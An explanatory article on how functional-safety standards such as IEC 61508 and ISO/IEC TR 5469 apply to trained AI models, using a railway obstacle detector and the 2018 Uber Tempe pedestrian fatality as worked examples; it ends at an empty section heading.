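# Safety assessment of AI components in safety-related systems

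## What a conventional safety assessment does

A safety-related system is one that must work correctly to keep the risk of harm to people, property or the environment tolerable. Examples are railway signalling, emergency braking, shutdown systems in chemical plants and the guards that stop a machine when someone reaches into it. In a safety assessment, an assessor, usually independent of the developer, examines whether the system meets its safety requirements before it enters service. Engineers developed the assessment methods for hardware that wears out and for software that programmers write to a specification. Developers now also want to use trained models in these systems. Trained models are mathematical functions whose behaviour comes from fitting them to data.

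The basic standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It applies to electrical, electronic and programmable systems in any industry. Sector standards based on it include IEC 62061 for machinery and IEC 61511 for process plants. European railways have their own related family, which includes EN 50128 and EN 50129. The current edition of IEC 61508 is the second, from 2010. National committees voted in 2025 on a draft of the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025). A further vote is due to close on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the publication date.

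### A train that must stop for an obstacle

Driverless metros have existed for decades, with platform doors and secured tracks to keep obstacles out of their way. A freight train running on an ordinary open line with no staff on board may meet a fallen tree or a stranded car, so a technical system has to replace the driver's lookout. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) analyses such a system for trains running at up to 120 km/h. Cameras and image-processing software detect obstacles, a control unit receives the result, and the brakes stop the train. According to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, railways do not yet use AI for this task because lives depend on it.

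The procedure begins with the hazard and risk analysis. Engineers describe the equipment, here the train, and its surroundings. They then list the ways it could cause harm and estimate how often each could happen and how severe the harm would be. For the obstacle detector, Gleirscher and colleagues name one top-level hazard, a false negative, in which the detector signals "no obstacle" although an obstacle is present. A false alarm delays the train but leaves it standing still, which is a safe state in most places.

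The engineers derive a safety function from the hazard. This is an action that brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to a particular hazardous event. For the train, the function is to brake in time whenever an obstacle lies on the track ahead. The distance this requires depends on the train's speed. Suppose the brakes slow the train by 0.5 metres per second every second, and one second passes between detection and braking. The train then travels about 135 metres before it stops from 40 km/h, and about 1,140 metres from 120 km/h. The detector must detect obstacles at least that far ahead, so the permitted speed becomes part of the safety requirements.

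A complete requirement also states how dependable the function has to be. IEC (2022), in an overview of the standard, gives the example of a pressure vessel. A valve must open within two seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, and this function must reduce the risk by a factor of 150. The hazard analysis determines what the function must do, and the risk assessment determines how dependable it must be.

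### Choosing the safety integrity level

IEC 61508 defines four levels of required dependability, called safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Each level has a maximum rate or probability of dangerous failure and requires a certain rigour of development. The limits below are from *Concepts and Requirements*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU).

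| SIL | Probability of dangerous failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.1 | below 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | below 0.01 | below 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | below 0.001 | below 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | below 0.0001 | below 10⁻⁸ |

The middle column applies to functions that are needed at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. The right-hand column applies to functions that are needed more often or work continuously. The two columns are consistent because one demand a year is about 10⁻⁴ demands per hour, so at that rate 0.1 failures per demand is about 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. The draft third edition does not allow targets below 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single system, because IEC regards these values as the best that relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

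To choose a level, engineers compare the risk without the safety function to the risk that society tolerates. In an example from IEC's overview, an accident with one death would happen about once in 10 years without protection. A safety function that reduces the frequency to about once in 800 years, a factor of 80, may fail on at most one in 80 demands. This is a probability of 0.0125, which lies within SIL 1.

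Assessors take account of other protection before they set the integrity level a component needs. *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (Foreste and Viacava, 2025) does this for the control modules of automated trains in a European research programme. Railways already have automatic train protection, an independent system that prevents a train from exceeding its permitted speed, so the new modules need not be the only safeguard against that risk. This credit assumes that the existing protection is fully independent of the new modules. Even with the credit, the safety analysis could not confirm the designers' assumption that the driving module could have the lowest grade of integrity, below SIL 1.

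For the obstacle detector of a slow freight train, Gleirscher and colleagues use a tolerable hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which corresponds to SIL 3. They reason that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. The German research project ATO-RISK also arrived at SIL 3 as the strictest level needed and described conditions under which a weaker level might be enough. The railway standards do not yet contain a value for driverless trains, so the figure is a well-argued proposal that could still change. A fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, accumulates five million hours annually. At exactly 10⁻⁷ per hour, it would miss one obstacle every two years on average.

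The choice of SIL does not depend on what is inside the detector. Braband and Schäbe (2020) point out in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that the analyst treats the control system as a black box at this stage, so a trained model gets its SIL in the same way as a relay circuit. Only the later steps, in which the developer has to show that the system reaches that level, can differ.

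### Development, verification, validation and assessment

Once the level is set, engineers allocate the safety requirements to particular systems, write a detailed specification for each one, and build them. Verification takes place at the end of each phase, when someone checks that the results meet the requirements the phase began with, for example that the software design covers every item in the software specification. Validation comes later and covers the complete, installed system. For the train, it would include test runs towards dummy obstacles to see whether it stops where the safety requirements specify.

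In a separate functional safety assessment, the assessor examines the hazard analysis, specifications, calculations and test records and decides whether together they justify the claimed SIL. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 specifies minimum levels of independence for the people who verify, validate, audit and assess. The procedure continues through operation and maintenance to decommissioning, and the engineers return to an earlier phase after any modification.

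The steps only help if results are passed between them. Foreste and Viacava found safety gaps in version 1.0.0 of the train modules' specification that an earlier project had identified in version 0.3.0. The earlier safety team had given the designers its list of hazards but had hardly any further contact with them, and the designers had resolved only some of the points.

Much of the obstacle-stopping function fits this procedure. Gleirscher and colleagues judge conventional methods sufficient for the train's reaction to an obstacle report and for its switch to a degraded mode when a sensor fails. But the existing railway standards do not cover obstacle detection if its behaviour comes from training.

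### Random and systematic failures

The evidence for a SIL has two parts, because IEC 61508 divides failures into two kinds. A random failure occurs at an unpredictable time, usually because a part has degraded, as when a relay contact welds shut or a camera's power supply burns out. Across many identical parts, however, these failures occur at a fairly stable rate that engineers can use in calculations.

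The NTNU text has a fire pump as an example. The pump fails to start in 2% of fires. If it starts, it has to run for three hours on average, with a failure rate of 0.01 per hour, which adds another 3%. With one fire every 20 years, the frequency of fires that the pump does not extinguish is

(0.02 + 0.01 × 3) × 1/20 = 0.0025 per year,

or one in 400 years. The 2% itself can come from a failure rate. If hidden faults arise at a rate λ, the probability that the idle pump is already broken t hours after its last test is roughly λt, and the average over a test interval of length τ is λτ/2. A rate of 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and one test a year (8,760 hours) give 2%. Testing twice a year halves that. A second, independent pump, tested at the same time, lowers the average probability that neither starts to (λτ)²/3, or about 0.05%.

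Because failure rates are uncertain, the standard also sets rules for the structure of the hardware. NTNU gives the example of a complex sensor in which 85% of failures are harmless or caught by the sensor's self-tests. To meet SIL 2, the designer must install at least two such sensors, whatever the calculated probability of failure, so that the function still works if one has a fault.

A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a design error, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. The definition in IEC 61508, which Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces, adds that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the like can eliminate it. All software errors are systematic, because software does not wear out. If a programmer enters the wrong braking curve for wet rails, every train with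 that program brakes too late on every wet day. A second computer running the same program produces the same error at the same moment, so the failure probabilities of the two computers cannot be multiplied as they were for the two pumps.

The assessment therefore assigns no failure rate to systematic failures. Developers counter them with precise specifications, restrictions on programming methods, reviews, tests and records that trace each requirement to the code that implements it. A higher SIL calls for more of these measures and closer examination. In the introduction to its draft, IEC acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". The standard still allows a developer who has met all its requirements to claim that the function achieves its target failure rate.

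This is a convention, and IEC says that the requirements behind it come from industrial experience and judgement. No one has confirmed by measurement that a SIL 3 development process leaves fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous software failures per hour. But there is good reason to give systematic failures this much attention. IEC's overview cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems, mostly in chemical plants and machinery. The primary cause was in the specification in 44% of the incidents, in design and implementation in 15%, in installation and commissioning in 6%, in operation and maintenance in 15%, and in later changes in 20%. So nearly two thirds of the faults were present before the systems entered service. The sample is small and includes only systems that went wrong, so it shows where faults arise but not how often.

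### The same division in aviation

Civil aviation makes the same distinction but uses two separate scales, which *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes. A quantitative safety objective is an upper limit on the average probability of an event that adversely affects safety, and the limit is lower for more severe effects. For "minor" effects, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload, the limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour. Engineers divide the objective among the parts of the aircraft, but in conventional systems they have to demonstrate only that the hardware meets its share.

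The aviation guidelines deliberately give software a development assurance level instead of a failure probability. The level sets how thoroughly the developer must look for and correct errors. A function whose failure would have worse effects gets both a stricter level and a lower permitted probability of failure. IEC 61508 uses a single safety integrity level (SIL) for both the failure rate and the rigour of development, which makes it easier to forget that only the hardware failure rate is calculated.

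### What a trained model is

A trained model is a function that turns inputs, such as camera images, into outputs, such as "obstacle" or "no obstacle". Braband and Schäbe compare training to drawing a straight line through measured points. The line has two parameters, its slope and its height, and the fitting procedure picks the values that bring it closest to the points. A neural network, the usual kind of model for images, works on the same principle with far more parameters. In its simplest form it computes

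F(x) = Σ vᵢ φ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

where x is the list of pixel values, φ is a fixed curve and the numbers vᵢ, wᵢ and bᵢ are the parameters. Developers collect images that people have labelled with the right answer, and a program adjusts the parameters step by step until the outputs match the labels as closely as it can make them. No programmer writes a rule for what a fallen tree looks like.

The images used for fitting are the training data. A good result on them proves little, because a model with enough parameters can reproduce its examples and still fail on new ones. Developers therefore set aside other labelled images as test data and measure the errors on those. The aim is generalisation, which means correct outputs for inputs outside the training data. Machine-learning engineers also use "validation data" to compare versions of a model during development. "Validation" has a different meaning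 in IEC 61508, where it refers to the validation of a complete system.

Test results only apply to inputs similar to those tested, so developers have to state the conditions under which the system is meant to work, called its operational design domain. The German project AutomatedTrain has a narrow one. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, it covers trains without passengers, running at no more than 40 km/h under full supervision by the European Train Control System, and excludes level crossings. Since the signalling already keeps trains apart, the project's object detection does not have to guard against collisions between trains.

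In use, the model is part of an AI component that also processes the model's inputs and outputs. If the parameters stay fixed after training, the model is deterministic. As Pai notes, an identical input then always gives an identical output. The model can still be wrong, because the training examples cover only a tiny part of all possible images and the fitted function only approximates the true relation between image and obstacle. Where the function deviates from that relation, the model gives the same wrong answer every time the same image occurs.

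A failure probability nevertheless makes sense for such a model, because chance determines which inputs arrive. Pai defines it as the sum of the probabilities of all inputs for which the output is wrong:

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) P(x),

where P(x) is the probability of input x, and 1(x) equals 1 if the model's output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose a detector misses every obstacle that stands against a low sun and finds all others. On a line where 1% of obstacles appear against a low sun, it misses 1% of them. On a line that runs due west, where the share is 5%, the same detector misses 5%, with not one parameter changed. Each miss is a systematic failure, yet over many journeys the misses have a frequency like that of random failures, which is why the conventional division does not fit trained models.

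## Why the conventional procedure is not enough for a trained model

In 2020, Braband and Schäbe, who work for the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, proposed keeping the conventional safety assessment for trained models and extending it. The conventional assessment assigns no failure rate to software, so the hardware can use up the whole permitted rate of dangerous failures. A trained model is a statistical model fitted to a sample of data, so it gives wrong answers at some rate, and these have to fit within the same permitted rate.

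The assessor also has to analyse the model, set aside part of the permitted failure rate for its errors, and otherwise treat it as a complicated mathematical model whose output is correct only with a certain probability. The analysis takes most of the effort. Assessors already analyse simpler models. If a train's computer calculates the stopping distance from a brake curve, the assessor compares the curve with the laws of mechanics or with another accepted model. The developer has to disclose the model for this purpose, and Braband and Schäbe demand the same for AI. But no law of nature specifies which patterns of pixels are fallen trees, so the assessor of an obstacle detector has nothing comparable to check the model against.

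ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in functional safety, follows the same approach and cites Braband and Schäbe for it. As a technical report, it contains no binding requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards republished it unchanged. The report's description of the approach does not mention a share of the failure rate for the model. It does state that tests can provide a statistical confidence limit for the error rate but no hard upper bound.

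### Four data sets with the same statistics

To show what can be wrong with a fitted model, Braband and Schäbe use four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. Each set has eleven points with an x value and a y value. In all four, the mean of x is 9, the mean of y is 7.5, and the straight line that fits best is

y = 3 + 0.5x.

The line also accounts for the same share of the variation in y in each set (R² = 0.67). An assessor who received only these figures would consider the four fits equally good, but the sets look very different on a graph.

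In the first set, the points scatter irregularly around a rising line, and the fit is appropriate.

In the second set, the points lie almost exactly on an arch that rises until x = 11 and then falls. The fitted straight line gives 10 at x = 14, where the measured value is 8.1. At x = 20 it would give 13, whereas the continued arch would give about −1. More data would not help, because no straight line can follow an arch. Similarly, an obstacle detector that processes one image at a time cannot learn how fast a car is approaching the track, however many single images it is trained on.

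In the third set, ten points lie on a line with a slope of 0.35. The eleventh, at x = 13, has a y value of 12.7, although 8.5 would fit the others. This outlier raises the fitted slope to 0.5, which makes the line more than 1 too high at x = 14. In training data, an outlier may be an image with a wrong label, which the developers should correct. It may also be a real but rare event, such as an overturned lorry on the track, which they should not delete.

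In the fourth set, ten points have the same x value of 8 and an average y value of 7. The remaining point is at x = 19 and y = 12.5, so the slope is

(12.5 − 7) / (19 − 8) = 0.5.

A single measurement determines the whole slope. If it had been 7, the line would be flat. The fault lies in the sampling, which provides no evidence between 8 and 19. A training set with thousands of summer images and one snow scene has the same weakness, because the detector's behaviour in winter depends on that one scene.

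The developer even has to choose how to measure a good fit. Suppose detector A misses 1 of 100 obstacles and raises 20 false alarms, while detector B misses 10 and raises 5 false alarms. B is better if every error counts the same, with 15 errors against 21. But if a missed obstacle counts ten times as much as a false alarm, A is better, with 30 points against 105. Braband and Schäbe therefore want the developer to justify the formula that scores the errors.

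An assessor can find faults in a function of two variables by drawing its graph, but needs other ways to find the same faults in a function of a million pixel values, which nobody can graph.

### Assumptions that no longer hold

IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, lists techniques for specifying, writing and testing programs. These techniques rely on properties of ordinary programs that trained models lack. TR 5469 describes most of these differences in its chapter on verification and validation.

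Conventional development starts from a written specification of what the program must do. For a trained model, the choice of training data and the formula for scoring errors take the place of that specification. The requirement "Detect every pedestrian" does not define every form in which a pedestrian can appear, such as a person in a wheelchair. Engineers can sometimes specify part of the function. For example, standards for sensors that protect people from machinery define person detection through measured values and tolerances, which apply to any technology. Conventional specifications have gaps too. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, gives the example of a rule that no vehicle may pass a red traffic light. This seemingly complete rule does not account for a defective light or a police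 officer waving traffic through.

If a conventional program does something unexpected, engineers can trace the wrong output back to the line of code that caused it, and from there to the requirement. If a train brakes too late on wet rails, they may find a wrong entry in the brake table. A neural network computes its output with a very large number of multiplications and additions, and none of its parameters stands for "wheelchair" or "wet rail". As IET points out, this makes it hard to explain the network's behaviour or to discover that a case is missing.

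Engineers also rely on being able to test one countermeasure at a time, because they usually design the countermeasures for different hazards not to interfere with each other. Suppose a detector often misses people in dark clothing, and the developers add 5,000 images of such people to the training data. Retraining changes parameters that the detector also uses to recognise fallen trees, so it may now miss more trees. Because no separate part of the model deals with dark clothing, the developers have to repeat the tests for all other hazards.

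Test coverage also loses much of its meaning. To measure structural coverage, testers of ordinary software record which statements and branches have run, and IEC 61508-3 includes 100% coverage of both among its techniques. This coverage is informative because a branch in the program often corresponds to a case in the problem, such as "rails are wet". A neural network typically has no such branches. It performs the same calculation for every image, so a single test image can run every statement, and 100% coverage proves almost nothing. Testing all possible inputs is impossible. Even a tiny image of 10 × 10 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, variants, which would take about 40 trillion years to test at a billion tests per second.

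The conventional treatment of systematic failures also assumes that careful work removes errors. Once a programmer corrects a wrong number in the brake table, the error is gone. The developers of a trained model cannot repair an individual wrong answer this way, because no single parameter causes it. They can add data and retrain the model, but according to TR 5469, even a well-designed data set does not guarantee that training produces the intended behaviour. The finished detector may miss a fallen tree even though nothing in it is broken. Safety engineers call this a functional insufficiency. Some errors will remain, so the assessor has to estimate how often they occur.

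Finally, a conventional program that has passed its tests should behave the same way next year. A trained model's error rate can change even if its parameters are fixed, because its inputs may drift away from the training data as seasons and surroundings change. If the model keeps learning in operation, the function it computes changes too. The classification scheme in TR 5469 therefore assumes that any AI that can affect a safety function finishes training before use. It accepts learning in operation only for AI that is separated from the safety function and has no influence on it.

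### Which techniques carry over

TR 5469 distinguishes three classes of AI technology. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. For Class II, they cover only part of what is needed, but developers can close the gap with additional methods. For Class III, no sufficient methods exist yet. An AI component can contain elements of different classes. The software libraries that carry out a neural network's multiplications are ordinary code and belong to Class I, whereas the network itself is more likely to belong to Class II or III.

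Annex A of TR 5469 goes through the techniques in IEC 61508-3 one by one. It applies to Class I elements, but many entries also contain remarks about the models. The table below summarises the main results.

| Technique in IEC 61508-3 | Use for AI according to Annex A |
|---|---|
| Black-box, interface and performance tests | Carry over |
| Probabilistic testing | Carries over, with a defined target probability and a systematically specified test set |
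| Fault trees and event trees | Carry over, and should also cover the preparation of data |
| Diverse redundancy | Carries over, and should include different training data as well as different software |
| Tracing software requirements to system requirements | Works for libraries, but can be difficult for models because their requirements are hard to define |
| Rules for programming languages and coding | Work for libraries, but very difficult for models |
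| Structural coverage and static analysis | Possible for libraries and for the code that describes the model, but less informative than usual |
| Limits on module size | Carry over if developers count nodes, connections or layers instead of lines of code |
| Certified tools | Difficult for training, which typically uses commercial off-the-shelf software |
| Formal proof | Possible for parts of a system, hardly for all of it |
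| Stateless design | Not appropriate |

Much of the standard remains usable. Nine of the ten techniques for testing and integrating software modules still apply, and the tenth, formal verification, applies in part. The finished model is easier to certify than the training. TR 5469 gives the example of TensorRT, a certified tool that converts a trained model into the program that runs in the product, while developers train the model with uncertified software such as TensorFlow.

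The entry on stateless design is puzzling. A stateless program produces its output from the current input alone. Annex A gives no reason for ruling out stateless design, and a network with fixed parameters that processes each image separately seems to be stateless.

The long list of usable techniques also provides limited reassurance, because most entries note only that the technique is applicable, without an example or any evidence that it finds errors. One of these techniques is black-box testing, in which the tester checks a program's outputs without regard to its internal structure. For ordinary software, the tester can divide the inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, such as all speeds between 40 and 60 km/h, and test a few values from each. If the program handles those values correctly, the tester can be reasonably confident about the rest of the group. The same technique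 provides much weaker evidence for a trained detector, because a detector that recognises one fallen tree may still miss the next one.

### The entry on artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

IEC 61508-3 contains a table of techniques for designing the structure of the software, with a recommendation for each SIL. The table lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" as "not recommended" for SIL 2 to SIL 4 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. A developer may still use a technique that is "not recommended" after justifying it and agreeing it with the assessor.

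Some engineers read the entry as a warning against AI in general. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, concludes that the standard advises against any use of AI above SIL 1. Braband and Schäbe disagree. They point to the words "fault correction" and read the entry as referring to AI that reacts to a fault within the control system. Suppose a speed sensor on a train fails, and an AI program decides during the journey how the remaining parts should take over its work. No one could predict what the control system would then do. The standard gives the same rating, at the same levels, to dynamic reconfiguration, which means rearranging a system while it runs. An obstacle detector does not correct faults in the control system, because its normal function is to recognise obstacles.

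The explanatory text in IEC 61508-7 describes AI that helps to predict and correct faults and to plan maintenance, using rules that engineers might derive from the specification and check against it. This description fits the rule-based programs of earlier decades much better than a network trained on images. The text therefore does not prohibit a trained obstacle detector, but it does not permit one either, because the standard still requires predictable behaviour and contains no method for demonstrating it for a trained model. Braband and Schäbe suggest that statistical predictability should be enough, but this goes beyond the text of the standard.

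It is uncertain whether the third edition will change the entry. According to TR 5469, the entry was under review in 2024 for future editions. The text IEC (2025) sent to the national committees is still a draft, so the 2010 wording still applies.

The European railway software standard, EN 50716, has a separate entry for "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" that is not restricted to fault correction, which leaves less room for interpretation. *Railway Applications*, a document on a planned amendment, includes guidance on possible uses of AI in areas not critical for safety. It would also clarify that the table mainly concerns the design of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to development tools. These changes would make it easier to use AI around a safety function, but they would not permit a trained obstacle detector.

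### Is a trained model just software?

Much of the system needs no new rules, because the computer that runs the model, the libraries and the program that passes the result to the brakes are conventional technology. IET adds that developers can also assure the learning algorithm, which adjusts the model's parameters, against conventional standards. Some developers regard machine learning as another way of writing software and see no need for new rules for any part of the system.

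According to TR 5469, existing standards are sufficient for a model if engineers set its parameters by hand or can analyse and verify them after training. A formula that predicts braking distance from speed and has two fitted parameters meets this condition, because an engineer can compare both values with the laws of mechanics. A neural network that processes images usually does not meet it, because people cannot understand and check its parameters.

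Salay and colleagues examined this view for cars in 2017, using ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Wäschle, Thaler and colleagues (2022), in *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving*, report their result. Systems with machine learning could meet a large part of the standard, but five problems remained:

- A system can create hazards through its interaction with people even if it does not malfunction.
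- Machine learning has its own types of faults, which result from the different way of developing it.
- The system is only as good as its training data, and these are always incomplete.
- The standard requires developers to divide software into a hierarchy of understandable parts, which is not possible for a neural network.
- Some of the required techniques make sense only for programs that consist of step-by-step instructions.

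Wäschle and colleagues conclude that such systems cannot fully satisfy the current standards. Rewriting the requirements might remove the fourth and fifth problems, but incomplete data would remain a problem under any wording.

### Should AI stay out of safety functions?

The IET comes close to the opposite position, that trained models have no place in safety functions. In its guide, it acknowledges that AI could improve safety by controlling phenomena that no one could control before, but doubts that anyone could trust it enough to replace conventional safety-related systems. It recommends caution where the consequences are severe and the uncertainty is large.

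Braband and Schäbe also give an argument for this position, although they do not adopt it. In 2020, they knew of no complete published safety argument for an AI application. They challenged other researchers to solve a much smaller problem than obstacle detection. Some points in a plane each belong to one of two classes, and nobody knows the rule that assigns them. The researcher may choose any method to separate the classes and has some influence over the number of points. The researcher must then state the assumptions under which the result would meet a recognised safety standard, and explain how to check these assumptions in practice. If no one can do this in two dimensions, they argue, at least some kinds of AI are unsuitable for safety-related use.

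Excluding trained models altogether nevertheless goes too far. Where a conventional solution exists, such as a fence or a light barrier, anyone using a trained model has to justify the additional uncertainty. But on an open railway line, recognising a fallen tree currently depends on a human driver, who also makes mistakes. IET itself notes that AI may decide more reliably than people in some situations, and that an occasional wrong decision may be acceptable if the consequences are small or a physical barrier protects people.

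TR 5469 includes an example of a trained model inside a safety function. A driverless vehicle carries materials around a warehouse, and a neural network uses camera images to estimate the distance to surrounding objects. Conventional software turns the estimates into a three-dimensional view, checks it for a safety violation and stops the motor if it finds one. TR 5469 assigns the network to Class II because developers can name methods for demonstrating each required property, such as robustness to changes in the images. The example is a plan for an assessment and contains no test results, so it does not show that such a vehicle would pass. For a model without suitable methods, which would belong to Class III, the exclusion is justified until such methods exist.

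## Hazard analysis and the role of the AI component

The extended assessment starts with hazards, as the conventional one does. Engineers can set the safety integrity level (SIL) without looking inside the control system, because the consequences of a wrong output do not depend on the technology that produced it. A fallen tree derails the train whether a neural network, a laser scanner or a human lookout missed it. If engineers chose a lower SIL because a model could not reach the higher one, the people on and around the train would bear the extra risk.

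The label "AI" does not indicate which safety integrity level (SIL) a product needs. According to Braband and Schäbe, a nursing robot that gives medicine or carries patients certainly needs a SIL, and so does an autonomous driving system. For speech recognition, the answer depends on what the equipment does with the recognised words. An assistance system normally needs no SIL, provided a human can always override it.

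The black-box view is enough to determine how dependable the function must be, but not what could make it fail. The hazard analysis has to cover the model's limits and the circumstances in which they matter, as well as broken parts and errors in the specification or the program.

### Harm with nothing broken

The car industry has a separate standard for such hazards, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency can lie in the specification of the whole vehicle's behaviour, for example if the developers never considered people who cross the road away from a pedestrian crossing. It can also lie in the specification or performance of a single electronic element, such as a camera that cannot distinguish a grey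 car from fog. ISO has listed the standard for revision since October 2025, but the 2022 edition still applies.

A functional insufficiency may go unnoticed for years until a particular circumstance, which ISO 21448 calls a triggering condition, exposes it. For example, a detector that misses every obstacle in front of a low sun has a functional insufficiency, and the low sun is its triggering condition. Engineers need to record the two together because neither is hazardous alone. BSI, the British standards body, gives the same pairing as the basis for choosing test cases.

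ISO (2022) divides the search for these pairs into planning algorithms, sensors and actuators, and foreseeable misuse by people. Engineers then assess whether the system's response to each triggering condition is acceptable. If it is not, they can modify the system, restrict its use, hand control to a person or take measures against misuse.

Suppose a low sun shortens the range of the freight train's obstacle detector to 500 metres. With a delay of one second and a deceleration of 0.5 m/s², a train travelling at v metres per second needs v + v² metres to stop, which is about 1,140 metres from 120 km/h. The engineers could add a radar, which the sun does not dazzle, or restrict the speed. To stop within 500 metres, the train could travel at no more than about 21.9 m/s (79 km/h). The restriction works only if the train can detect that the sun is dazzling its camera, and the engineers also have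 to analyse this new function.

This step produces a list of insufficiencies with their triggering conditions, the harm each pair could cause and the chosen countermeasures. The list can never be complete for an open railway line, because no one can think of every object that might lie on the track. Later tests and operating experience have to reveal what the analysts missed.

### When a wrong output becomes dangerous

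A wrong output from the model is not by itself a hazard. Suppose the train's camera takes ten images per second and an obstacle comes into view at 1,500 metres. At 120 km/h, the train moves 3.3 metres between images and has about 360 metres, or more than 100 images, before it must begin stopping. One missed image at the beginning has no effect. But if the model misses the obstacle in every image until it is 840 metres away, the train begins stopping 300 metres too late and hits the obstacle at about 62 km/h. At 40 km/h, the train needs only 135 metres to stop, so the same misses would be harmless.

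The software that processes the model's output matters as much as distance and speed. Designers often require several detections before the train brakes, because a single false detection could otherwise stop it unnecessarily. Suppose the software reports an obstacle only after three detections in a row, and the model repeatedly detects the obstacle in two images and misses it in the next. The model is right in two thirds of the images, but the software never reports the obstacle. If the software required only two detections in any three successive images, it would report the obstacle almost immediately. Engineers therefore cannot derive the danger from the model's error rate alone, because it also depends on the order of the errors and on the later processing.

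A human operator can interrupt this chain only by noticing the problem in time. If a remote operator needs ten seconds to understand a warning and apply the brakes, a train at 120 km/h travels 333 metres in that time. The hazard analysis has to include this distance and the chance that the operator is looking elsewhere.

### The accident in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with an automated driving system killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own driving system. The system was driving a route that Uber had mapped in advance, while a human operator sat behind the wheel and was supposed to intervene in an emergency. The pedestrian, a 49-year-old woman, was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any pedestrian crossing. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving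 System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's data.

The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away and the car was travelling at 71 km/h. From then on, the system tracked her continuously, mainly with lidar (which measures distances with laser light), but never classified her as a pedestrian.

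| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several changes between vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
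| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The wrong labels became dangerous because of how the software used them. To predict where an object would go, the software combined its earlier positions with a typical goal for its class. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, but it assigned no goal to an unknown object and treated it as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and began predicting again from a single point. The discarded positions would have shown that the woman was moving steadily across the road towards the car's lane.

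Even a correct label might not have been enough, because the designers had not included crossing the road outside a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign to pedestrians. The software could still predict such a path from a pedestrian's measured movement, but only if it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around what it treated as a stationary object. At 1.2 seconds, it could no longer do so and registered an emergency. Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, so that it could check the hazard and the operator could take over. This was meant to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. The operator received no warning when the suppression began. After that second, the software was allowed to brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it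 sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking fully to reduce the force of the impact.

The design limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, although the car could have braked at about 9 on that road. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the emergency began. It needed about 27 metres to stop from 70 km/h with the permitted braking.

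An analyst who examined only the one-second suppression would have overlooked a second limit, which restricted how quickly the braking could increase. Because of this limit, removing the suppression alone would have achieved little. The car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum permitted braking. A rough calculation, which ignores delays in the brakes themselves, gives an impact speed of about 56 km/h if the car had started braking at once, compared with the actual 63 km/h. After the accident, Uber raised the limit on the increase from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed, which lowers the calculated impact speed to about 37 km/h.

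The remaining protection was the operator. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down again about six seconds before the car hit the woman, looked up one second before impact, and started to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, which would probably have been enough to avoid the collision or reduce its severity.

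The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The radars of the two systems operated on the same frequencies, and the brake module could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of the woman's movement. Its system prevented the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the system's stated upper limit for pedestrians was 69 km/h, slightly below the car's approach speed. However, a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research supports the result. A standard car of the same model avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

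### Foreseeable hazards

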